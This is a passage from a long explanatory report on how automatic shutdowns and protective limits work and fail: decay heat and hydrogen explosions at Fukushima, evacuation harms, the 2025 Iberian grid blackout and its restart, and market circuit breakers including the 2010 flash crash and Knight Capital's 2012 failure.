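| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 MW |

After shutdown, the fuel's heat output falls quickly at first and then very slowly. Between the first hour and the end of the first day, it drops by only a little more than half. After a day, the fuel still gives off 13 megawatts, enough to boil away about 21 tonnes of water an hour. Over the first day, it gives off as much heat as in nearly nine minutes at full power, enough to boil away almost 700 tonnes.

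Shutting down a reactor therefore only begins the response, as shutting down an AI service can when other organizations depend on it. How long a reactor emergency lasts depends mainly on how long operators can keep supplying water and power.

### How the Fukushima reactors shut down and still melted

Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi were running when the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and all three shut down automatically as designed. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and emergency generators took over. The tsunami then flooded the electrical equipment.

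Unit 1 lost one of its two emergency power systems at about 15:36, according to *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. The reactor had shut down 50 minutes earlier. Assuming it had operated for a year before that, the formula gives a remaining heat output of about 15 megawatts, roughly 1% of its full thermal power.

Unit 1 also had isolation condensers, which can cool a reactor without pumps by turning its steam back into water. To contain leaks, a safety circuit closes the condensers' valves if it detects a broken pipe. The Nuclear Regulation Authority thinks this circuit may have lost its battery power and closed the valves as if a pipe had burst, while there was still enough AC power to move them. This would have helped to stop the cooling, but the authority could not confirm the sequence because nobody knows exactly when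 each power panel failed.

Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by steam from the reactors, and these pumps kept working for longer. Eventually they failed too, the water boiled down and the fuel in all three reactors melted. As at Three Mile Island, the process produced hydrogen, which collected in the reactor buildings and exploded at Unit 1 on 12 March and at Unit 3 on 14 March (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2013).

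The containments held nitrogen instead of air so that hydrogen could not burn inside them, but the buildings around them contained ordinary air. Experts had considered the hydrogen inside the containments but not what would happen if it leaked out. An adviser to the prime minister told the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun that "no expert had predicted that a hydrogen explosion would occur" in the buildings, according to Facts and Details.

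### Hydrogen from Unit 3 to Unit 4

Unit 4 also exploded, at 6:12 on 15 March. The explosion was puzzling because the unit had been under maintenance and its reactor contained no fuel. Observers suspected the used fuel in its storage pond, but an inspection on 30 April found no serious damage there, according to World Nuclear News' *Theory for Fukushima Daiichi 4 explosion* (2011).

The hydrogen in Unit 4 had come from Unit 3. On the morning of 13 March, operators opened a vent to relieve pressure in Unit 3's containment. The gas was meant to leave through a tall exhaust stack, but the two units shared that stack and their pipes joined before reaching it, so some of the gas flowed into Unit 4 instead.

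*Evaluation of the fraction of Unit-3 vent gas that flowed into Unit-4*, by the plant's operator, TEPCO, traces the design decisions that made this possible. Engineers had added the vent for severe accidents and, for most of its length, reused pipes from an existing system that filters air from the reactor building. Unit 4's valves on that system opened automatically when the power failed. Unit 4 also had no dampers behind the system's filters to hold back a reverse flow, although Unit 3 had check valves in the equivalent place.

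The company modeled the pipes and calculated that about 35% of the vented gas had entered Unit 4, carrying 300 to 500 kg of hydrogen. The Nuclear Regulation Authority separately estimated that the damage required at least about 400 kg. Only the upper half of the company's range meets that figure, but the range is uncertain, partly because nobody knows how much water was in Unit 3's containment. TEPCO (2012) also found that Unit 4's filters were more radioactive on the side nearer the stack, as one would expect if the gas had come in from that direction.

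The two reactor buildings were separate, but pipes connected them in a way that mattered only during a severe accident. The pipes also connected two levels of defense, because the air filters were for accidents that designers had planned for (Level 3) and the vent was for worse ones (Level 4). In its current training material on reactor design, the IAEA (2024) asks for independence mainly between these two levels.

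A valve's automatic default can protect against one danger and still be unsafe in a different accident. At Fukushima's Unit 1, valves that probably closed when power failed blocked cooling, and at Unit 4, valves that opened when power failed let in hydrogen. The designers chose the first default to guard against a burst pipe and the second to guard against contaminated air inside a building.

Similar couplings could undermine the case for small modular reactors, which hold less radioactive material than large ones and often remove heat without pumps. Several may be built on one site and share a control room or a fuel pool. According to the IAEA addendum, if regulators base the safety zone on the failure of one module, a flood that damages several at once would have unacceptable consequences beyond the site.

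### Filtered venting

Operators can vent a containment, releasing some of its gas so that the pressure does not break it. A filter makes the release far less harmful by trapping iodine, cesium and other particles, typically in water or metal fibers. Xenon and krypton pass through because they hardly react with anything, but for the same reason the body absorbs very little of them.

A simple comparison shows how much the filter matters. Suppose that a containment holds a certain amount of airborne iodine and that all of it will escape if the containment breaks. Venting everything through a filter that traps 99% releases 1% of the iodine. If the chance of a break without venting is above 1%, venting reduces the expected release. With a filter that traps 90%, the chance has to be above 10%, and with no filter at all venting would never reduce the expected amount. (In practice even an unfiltered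 vent can help, because operators can stop it once the pressure falls, choose when to open it, or pass the gas through water first.)

The vents at Fukushima had no dedicated filters, although the gas from Unit 3 passed through a chamber partly filled with water, which would have caught some of the iodine. TEPCO planned filtered vents for its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant that share no pipes with other units or with other systems in the same unit. Separate pipes matter as much as the filter because vented gas can explode as well as contaminate. Japan's atomic energy research agency, JAEA (2013), compared the main investigations of the accident. Most of them attributed the explosions at Units 1 and 3 to hydrogen leaking directly from the containments, but JAEA noted that operators had vented both units shortly beforehand and called for more study of whether the venting had contributed.

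Deliberate releases can also help after an accident. In July 1980, operators at Three Mile Island vented about 43,000 curies of krypton from the reactor building, and people entered the building that month for the first time since the accident. The krypton was over 2,000 times as radioactive as all the iodine that had escaped, but much less dangerous to people living nearby.

### Harm from the evacuation

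When the barriers leak, the remaining defense is to move people away or keep them indoors. Japan's government ordered everyone within 3 km of Fukushima Daiichi to leave on the evening of 11 March and extended the order to 20 km the next day. On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors. It later moved most residents out of more distant areas where they might receive more than 20 millisieverts in a year, roughly nine times Japan's average natural background dose.

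Not every protective measure worked. Stable iodine tablets can keep the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine if people take them in time. Fukushima Prefecture sent out about a million tablets, but according to UNSCEAR people did not take them consistently. Local officials did not carry out a 16 March instruction for anyone still within 20 km of the plant to take tablets, because they believed everyone had already left.

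The evacuation itself killed people. More than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant died during the move or soon after, many after long journeys without proper medical care. Fukushima Prefecture now counts more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", a category that covers deaths from indirect effects, such as exhaustion, interrupted treatment or suicide, but not deaths caused directly by the earthquake or tsunami.

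That total may include deaths that the nuclear evacuation did not cause. Local panels decide which deaths qualify, partly so that families can receive compensation, and some of the dead had lost their homes to the tsunami. But neighboring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed several times more people than in Fukushima, has recorded fewer than 1,000 disaster-related deaths. This suggests that the nuclear accident and the long displacement that followed account for a large part of Fukushima's total, though the exact share is unclear.

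People disagree more sharply about whether the evacuation was a mistake. Critics point out that radiation doses were low. UNSCEAR estimates that adult evacuees received less than about 6 millisieverts on average, compared with around 30 at Chernobyl. But the doses were low partly because people left, and partly because the wind blew most of the release out to sea. On 12 March, officials could not have known how much would escape or which way it would go.

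The case against moving everyone immediately is strongest for frail patients. The epidemiologist Shuhei Nomura and colleagues followed residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma, a city north of the plant, and found that their death rate after the disaster was about 2.7 times the earlier rate. The increase varied widely between homes, and one had no increase, which suggests that preparation and care mattered a great deal. Radiation-induced cancer is also much less of a threat to an 85-year-old, because it might take decades to develop. Such patients would probably have been safer sheltering in place with staff and supplies until suitable transport arrived, whereas healthy families with children could leave at much lower risk.

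Even a small release of radiation can drive many people from their homes. More than 100,000 people fled the area around Three Mile Island, according to ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, although the average dose to those nearby was about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. The President's Commission found that the accident's main effect on health was mental stress. Limiting the damage was far more dangerous at Chernobyl, where firefighters had to put out burning roofs before the fire reached the other reactors, and more than a hundred emergency workers developed acute radiation sickness.

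## Disconnection and restart on power grids: the Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the power grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. About 55 million people lost electricity (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*), and the collapse took less than 90 seconds. The automatic defenses worked as designed, and one of them protected the rest of Europe, but another could not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

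### What keeps a grid in step

Most of mainland Europe shares one alternating-current (AC) grid, which runs at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). The large generators in conventional power stations all rotate in step with this frequency. Bialek compares them to balls hanging from a web of elastic strings. If one string breaks, the remaining balls bounce for a while, but the other strings keep them together.

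A standard formula describes how strongly two areas pull on each other:

P = (V₁V₂/X) sin δ

P is the power flowing between the areas, V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends of the line, X is the line's opposition to alternating current, and δ is the angle by which the generators at one end lead those at the other. When one area starts to fall behind, the angle grows and more power flows toward that area, which brings it back into step. Beyond 90 degrees, less power flows as the angle grows, so the area falls further behind, and power soon surges back and forth along the line. Engineers call this loss of synchronism.

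Frequency shows whether supply matches demand. If customers use more power than the turbines supply to the generators, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid.

Voltage is more local. It depends on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors supply it and raise the voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so each region needs its own equipment to control it.

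### Shedding load, splitting the grid and starting again

Load shedding, one of grid operators' three main tools for limiting a failure, automatically disconnects some customers so that the others keep their supply. In Spain, pumps at hydroelectric storage plants switch off first, when the grid's frequency falls to 49.5 and 49.3 Hz, and other customers follow in six steps between 49.0 and 48.0 Hz, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025). In August 2019, a frequency failure on Britain's grid cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), but most of the country kept its power.

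Operators can also split the grid into islands, which are sections that each run on their own generators and at their own frequency. Relays (automatic switches) open the lines between two areas when they detect a loss of synchronism. Each island then has to balance its own supply and demand, starting with a shortage if it was importing power or a surplus if it was exporting.

Load shedding and islands limit how far a failure spreads. If an area still goes completely dark, operators need a black start to limit how long the outage lasts. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any, so operators begin with the few, often hydroelectric, that can start without outside power and then use them to supply the others.

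### From the first trips to the blackout

The weather on 28 April was mild and sunny, and wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity. In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid twice began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol, reconnecting lines and reducing Spain's exports. This stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because a long line behaves partly like a capacitor and partly like a coil:

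Q = ωCV² − ωLI²

Q is the net reactive power the line supplies, V is its voltage, I is its current, C and L are its capacitance and inductance, and ω is 2π times the frequency. The first term stays fairly steady, but the second shrinks quickly when less current flows, so a lightly loaded line pushes the voltage up. Putting lines back into service spread the current across more of them, and cutting exports reduced the total current.

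At 12:32:00 the voltage was still within Spain's limits. Large wind and solar plants then cut their output by about 500 MW, and some small generators disconnected for unknown reasons. The table is based on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation by the association of European grid operators. The times for the link to Morocco and the last link to France come from Modern Power Systems (2025), and the load-shedding times come from the Spanish government.

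| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips (disconnects automatically), cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The AC link to Morocco opens, and the shedding of customers begins |
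| 12:33:21 | The last AC line to France opens |
| 12:33:22 | The frequency falls past the last of the six shedding steps |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

The blackout cut off all electricity demand in mainland Spain and Portugal. The loss was 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Power Peak Digest.

Each trip raised the voltage for the plants still running, because it reduced the current on the lines and removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so a plant that stopped generating also stopped absorbing. The higher voltage then tripped more plants. R in the 1/(1 − R) rule for cascades had evidently risen above 1.

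The relays disconnected these plants to protect the plants' own equipment, but each disconnection put the neighboring plants in more danger. Some relays also acted too early. When the transformer near Granada tripped, the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts (kV), well below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the expert panel found that some plants had set their relays to trip at a lower voltage than the rules required, and that some relays tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the third group tripped.

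Even correct settings would have left little margin. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe, and some plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kV.

The usual methods for studying cascades were also poorly suited to this one, because they track how power shifts from a failed line to other lines and overloads them. In this blackout, the failure spread from plant to plant through rising voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) notes that standard security checks do not consider the thresholds of the relays inside plants.

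### Why load shedding did not stop the collapse

Load shedding is a remedy for too little generation. Spain had too little by 12:33:20, and the relays responded correctly as the frequency fell through all six thresholds for disconnecting customers in about 1.4 seconds. But the generators were disconnecting because the voltage was too high, and shedding customers did nothing to lower it. The voltage was 456 kV at one plant just as customer shedding began, and 485 kV on a line elsewhere less than three seconds later.

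Shedding probably made the voltage problem worse. Bialek says it did, because it disconnected equipment that was absorbing reactive power and further reduced the current on the lines. ENTSO-E's diagram of the causes also shows customers' load and generators absorbing even less reactive power. However, Bialek reports that the investigation found blocking the shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

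EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note paid for by the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, warns that load shedding tends to speed up a collapse on grids where voltage is too high and there are too few means of controlling it. EPRI makes this point about grids in general and does not apply it to the events of 28 April.

The panel also tested whether more inertia would have helped. Inertia is the tendency of heavy rotating generators to keep turning at the same speed, and it slows a fall in frequency. In the panel's simulations, even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

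More capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade, and Spain had some in reserve in its shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage when operators connect them. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, partly because operators had disconnected some of them during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. Staff had to connect the rest by hand, but only 22 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of synchronism.

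In France, about half of this equipment switches automatically. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, during which 35 such devices switched in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse. An active limit has to measure the quantity that is going wrong, which trading halts that respond only to prices can also fail to do. The panel therefore recommended automatic control of shunt reactors and defense plans that respond to fast changes in voltage.

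Load shedding needs changes even for ordinary shortages. When a relay disconnects a neighborhood with many solar panels, the grid loses their generation along with the demand, and around midday on a sunny day it may lose more generation than demand. The panel suggested blocking disconnection wherever a neighborhood is sending power into the grid. EPRI says that over the past five years, shedding schemes around the world have delivered less than operators expected, and that some operators now monitor how much load each step would remove.

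### How separation protected the rest of Europe

Before the lines to France disconnected, the rest of Europe was helping to supply Spain with power. Spain's net imports from France peaked at 3,807 MW at 12:33:19.6, but 0.9 seconds later 5,587 MW was flowing from Spain into France.

The formula for P predicts that reversal after a loss of synchronism. The flow swings from its maximum in one direction to its maximum in the other when δ changes by 180 degrees, or half a cycle. Here that took 0.9 seconds, which implies an average frequency gap of about 0.55 Hz and fits the Spanish measurements from that time. Once synchronism was lost, the connection could no longer provide steady support, and it exposed the French grid to large surges. Relays opened the last AC lines a second later.

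ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance in the rest of the European system. France lost about 7 MW of demand, and one nuclear power plant tripped. The report does not estimate what would have happened if the lines had stayed connected, so the number of people the separation protected is unknown.

When the grid split, Portugal was still connected to Spain and blacked out with it. Portugal had no generator trips before 12:33:18, and its wind and solar plants above 1 MW help to control voltage. According to Bialek, it had no voltage problems until Spain brought it down. Cutting Portugal off from Spain in time would have required a decision within seconds, and would have left it short of the power it was importing from Spain. EPRI discusses isolating an area with excessive voltage to save the rest of a grid, but calls this very risky and difficult to design.

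Nobody in the Balearic Islands lost power. The islands receive electricity from the mainland through a direct-current cable, which doesn't tie the two grids to the same frequency. When the mainland grid collapsed, the islands lost 96.5 MW of supply and their frequency fell to 49.009 Hz, just above the level at which the mainland starts to disconnect customers. The islands' own generators then made up the loss.

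### Two separations in 2021 that worked

On 8 January 2021, a switch connecting two parts of a substation at Ernestinovo, Croatia, tripped because it was carrying too much current. The power moved to other lines, several of which also tripped, and within a minute the continental grid had split into a northwestern and a southeastern part. The northwest was about 6,000 MW short of power, and its frequency fell to about 49.74 Hz. The southeast had a surplus, and its frequency rose to about 50.6 Hz.

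Operators in France and Italy had contracts that let them disconnect large industrial customers in an emergency. Disconnecting them cut demand in the northwest by about 1,700 MW, and generators and neighboring grids covered most of the remaining gap. Only about 230 MW of other load lost power across both parts of the grid, and operators reconnected the two parts after 63 minutes. Even including the industrial customers, the load disconnected was about a sixteenth of what Spain and Portugal lost in 2025.

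The two parts survived because they were large, their generators stayed connected, and the imbalance was small compared with total demand. Spain and Portugal met none of these conditions in 2025. Their generators were already disconnecting when the lines opened, and the imbalance kept growing afterwards.

In an earlier incident, on 24 July 2021, a wildfire in southern France knocked out transmission lines, and Spain and Portugal were separated from the rest of the continental grid for about an hour. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* says that some customers lost power but the grid suffered no major damage. Spain and Portugal had been importing electricity, so the separation caused a shortage and the frequency fell. Load shedding brought supply and demand back into balance, which it could not do in April 2025, when the problem was voltage.

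### Restarting Spain and Portugal

Spain restarted its grid partly with help from its neighbors. By 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, France was supplying voltage to a substation at Hernani, near the border, and Morocco followed at 13:04. Operators also used hydroelectric plants to create islands within Spain. They added power stations and customers to each island a little at a time, because a large block of demand could have pulled a small island's frequency down again. When two islands were stable, operators joined them.

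Portugal began restoring power with two black-start plants and reconnected to the European grid through Spain at 18:36, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Its transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, about 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's at about 04:00, after nearly 16 hours.

Many homes and businesses in Spain waited longer than that, because local networks still had to reconnect them. According to the Spanish government's report, about half of demand was back late in the evening and 99.95% of supply by 07:00 the next morning, more than 18 hours after the collapse. If supply returned at a steady pace between these points, the average outage, weighted by demand, lasted about 10 hours, so nearly all the harm, measured in user-hours without power, came from the slow restart.

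Several problems slowed the restart. Black-start attempts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and other areas, which then had to wait for power from neighboring zones. The connection to Morocco dropped out at 14:34, and the island in southern Spain had to start again. Telephone systems failed at some power plants and local network companies. Solar panels that nobody could control remotely made small islands unstable, because reconnecting a section of network could add generation when operators expected it to add demand.

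Some customers could not safely wait for power, including Spain's nuclear plants, which had to keep removing decay heat. At 14:46, more than two hours after the collapse, all of the plants confirmed that they had a secure outside supply for their auxiliary systems.

The panel wants realistic black-start tests at least every three years, joint training for grid operators and power companies, and at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks. A black-start plant is easy to neglect because years may pass before anybody needs it.

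### How much connection is best

A connection to a neighboring grid helps in an emergency, but it can also let the neighbor's failure spread. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012) studied this trade-off in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*. In their model, small units of load land at random on the points of a network. When the load at a point reaches the number of its links, the point becomes overloaded and passes one unit along each link, which may overload its neighbors. A small fraction of the load disappears along the way, so cascades eventually end.

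In a model of two separate power networks, adding a few links between them made the largest cascades in each less likely, because an overloaded network could pass some of its load to the other. Beyond a certain number, more links made large cascades more likely. The extra links gave cascades more routes from one network into the other. They also increased the capacity of the points they joined, so the two networks together could hold more load, which fed larger cascades. In one simulated pair, the risk to each network was lowest when about 7.5% of its points had a link to the other.

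Spain cannot use that percentage to decide how many power lines to build. Electricity flows through every available path according to physical laws, rather than passing in equal units to the nearest neighbors. The model omits voltage, so it could not have produced the cascade of 28 April. It also omits the use of links to restart a dark grid. Its links stay in place during a cascade, whereas relays can disconnect the lines between Spain and France.

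Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's grid and has an interest in how others explain the blackout, said that connections to neighbouring grids were crucial to the recovery and that reinforcing them should remain a priority. But Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling their capacity would neither have stopped the blackout nor sped up the recovery, according to The Sun Malaysia.

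Both could be right about the recovery. Outside power within minutes was very valuable, but much of the later delay came from failed black starts, unstable islands and poor communications inside Spain, which a second set of lines would not have fixed. Cortinas has the stronger case on preventing the blackout, because reactive power has to come from nearby.

If the lines between two grids can be opened, a grid can receive help for most of a disturbance and still disconnect when the connection becomes dangerous. According to EPRI, operators increasingly open these lines only when absolutely necessary, so that grids can share resources for longer. In 2025, this gave Spain a few more seconds of imports, and the relays still opened the lines soon enough to protect France.

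## Automatic halts in financial markets: 2010, 2012 and 2016

Prices on a stock exchange can collapse almost as fast as a power grid, because computers place orders far faster than people can check them. Many exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. US exchanges adopted their first in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost 22.6% in one day. The halts were meant to give people time to gather information instead of trading in a panic. But unlike the equipment in a power grid, traders can anticipate a halt, because they know the threshold, and act before the market reaches it.

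### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when US traders were already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC, which regulates US stock markets, investigated jointly. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) presents their findings on how the selling led to more selling.

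The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then tried to sell them. With few other buyers, they passed the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster while real demand was disappearing.

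The cascade rule gives a rough estimate of how strong such a loop can be. If each contract changes hands m times within a minute, each contract the program sells leads it to sell another R = 0.09 × m contracts. At five trades per contract, R is 0.45 and the loop nearly doubles the program's sales over the next few minutes. Above 11 trades per contract, R exceeds 1 and the selling keeps accelerating until the program runs out of contracts.

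The fall also spread to the stock market because some traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching stocks. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to the regulators, selling pressure eased somewhat during the pause and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

This sequence fits the idea that the pause caused the recovery but doesn't prove it. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), went further than the regulators and said that the pause ultimately led to the rally. In earlier testimony, CME Group pointed out that futures stopped falling at the pause, while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept dropping. This contrast is better evidence than timing alone because the two markets had moved almost in step until then, but it comes from a single afternoon, and buyers might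 have returned without the pause. The original seller's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery did not require it to stop.

The pause did not protect individual stocks. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and some firms then withdrew from the market. Like the relays on Spain's solar plants, these cut-offs protected their owners but made things worse for everyone else. With few buyers left, some sell orders matched placeholder bids as low as a penny. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

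The stock exchanges' market-wide breaker did not halt trading, because its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell about 9%, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by exchanges and trading firms. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. Exchanges later lowered the thresholds to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. A 7% or 13% fall before 3:25 p.m. now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall at any time stops it for the day. Regulators also banned the placeholder bids and introduced limits on price moves in individual stocks.

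### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Stopping one firm whose software is malfunctioning is much less disruptive than stopping the whole market. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of US stock trading, had no automatic way to stop its order router, the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the result, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

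The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter made Power Peg stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

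Staff installed the new code over several days but missed one of the eight servers. Installing it in stages did not reveal the mistake, probably because no orders carried the flag until the exchange's program began. On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

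After the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of stocks it did not own. It lost over $460 million. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

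Knight's engineers searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders were still arriving, and they now triggered the old function on those servers too, causing the same error as on the eighth.

A rollback should return a system to a version known to work. Knight's old version had been harmless only while no order carried the flag, and nobody had tested it with the orders now coming in. Disconnecting the router first would have been safer, because Knight's unwanted positions would have stopped growing, though it would still have had to close them. The SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

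### Limits on orders before they reach the market

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. Their controls must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

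Most of Knight's order checks ran before orders entered the router, so those checks could not catch the router's own errors. A check has to come after the last component that can go wrong. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades were accumulating, but no software enforced it. The monitoring tool did not display the limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

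Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at the limit would have stopped the router in about a second, and a block at $100 million would have stopped it in about 40 seconds. Knight might have needed the higher limit because the account also held positions from other sources. A market-wide circuit breaker would probably not have helped, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts, which would have had little effect on an index.

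Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not broadly review whether others could also send faulty orders. It later paid $12 million to settle charges over the 2012 failure, in the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

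### China's breaker of January 2016

After a turbulent 2015, China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 major Chinese stocks, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that it reached the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index reached both again, and the session lasted 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that day.

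Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when the circuit breaker halted trading for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54%. The index fell another 200 points within 24 minutes of the restart, which closed the market for the day. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reports a consensus that the thresholds were too low. The small gap between the two thresholds, and the threat of closure, may also have added to the selling after the first halt.

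### How an approaching halt can speed up selling

The magnet effect is the tendency of prices to fall faster as they approach a threshold because traders expect a halt. Chen, Petukhov and Wang, later joined by Hao Xing, built a model in which this happens even though nobody panics. In the model, optimistic and pessimistic investors disagree about how fast a stock's payout will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of the stock.

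Without a breaker, the price is an average of what each group thinks the stock is worth, weighted by wealth. Their formula can be rearranged as:

1/S = w/S_O + (1 − w)/S_P

Here S is the market price, S_O and S_P are the prices that would prevail if everyone were an optimist or a pessimist, and w is the optimists' share of total wealth. If S_O is 100, S_P is 90 and the optimists have 80% of the wealth, the price is about 97.8.

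Now suppose that a large enough fall closes the market until the payout. Investors who still have loans when it closes cannot sell if bad news arrives, and might lose everything. The optimists therefore have to sell stock to repay their loans before the closure, and only the pessimists can buy it. The price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to hold the extra shares. In this example, the price has to be 90 at the moment of closure, 8% below the 97.8 it would otherwise be.

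Investors expect this, so the optimists begin selling earlier and the price becomes more volatile as it nears the threshold. Surprisingly, the effect is stronger when there are few pessimists. If they have only 5% of the wealth, the price without a breaker is about 99.4, so it has further to fall to reach 90.

In the model, a breaker makes large falls more likely, so regulators who choose a threshold using data from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often the market will reach it. They may then set the threshold too close to ordinary price movements.

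These results apply most directly to a closure for the rest of the day, like China's 7% rule, because a 15-minute halt stops investors from trading for much less time. The 2017 version also assumes a market that works perfectly, so a halt has little to fix. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), finds that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall.

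### What happened in March 2020

The US breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, each time after the S&P 500 fell 7%. The times and lows below come from the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group.

| Date | Halt began | Day's low | Further fall beyond 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | 1.0 points |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | 2.6 points |
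| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | 5.2 points |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | 2.8 points |

The group argues that there was no magnet effect, because the index kept falling after each halt but never reached the next threshold at 13%. Its fall on 11 March also stopped at 6.07%, without a halt. This is reasonable evidence that the 13% threshold did not pull prices down, but weaker evidence about the 7% threshold. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, after bad news overnight, one of them after a single second. The index had a long approach to the 7% threshold during normal trading only on 18 March.

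Studies that looked more closely at trading just before halts disagree about whether traders rush to sell. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that price falls appeared to accelerate toward the threshold. But a study by WFE, the exchanges' industry association, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examined halts in several countries and found lower trading volume before most of them. Prices can fall faster on lower volume if buyers withdraw, so an accelerating fall does not by itself show that sellers are rushing.

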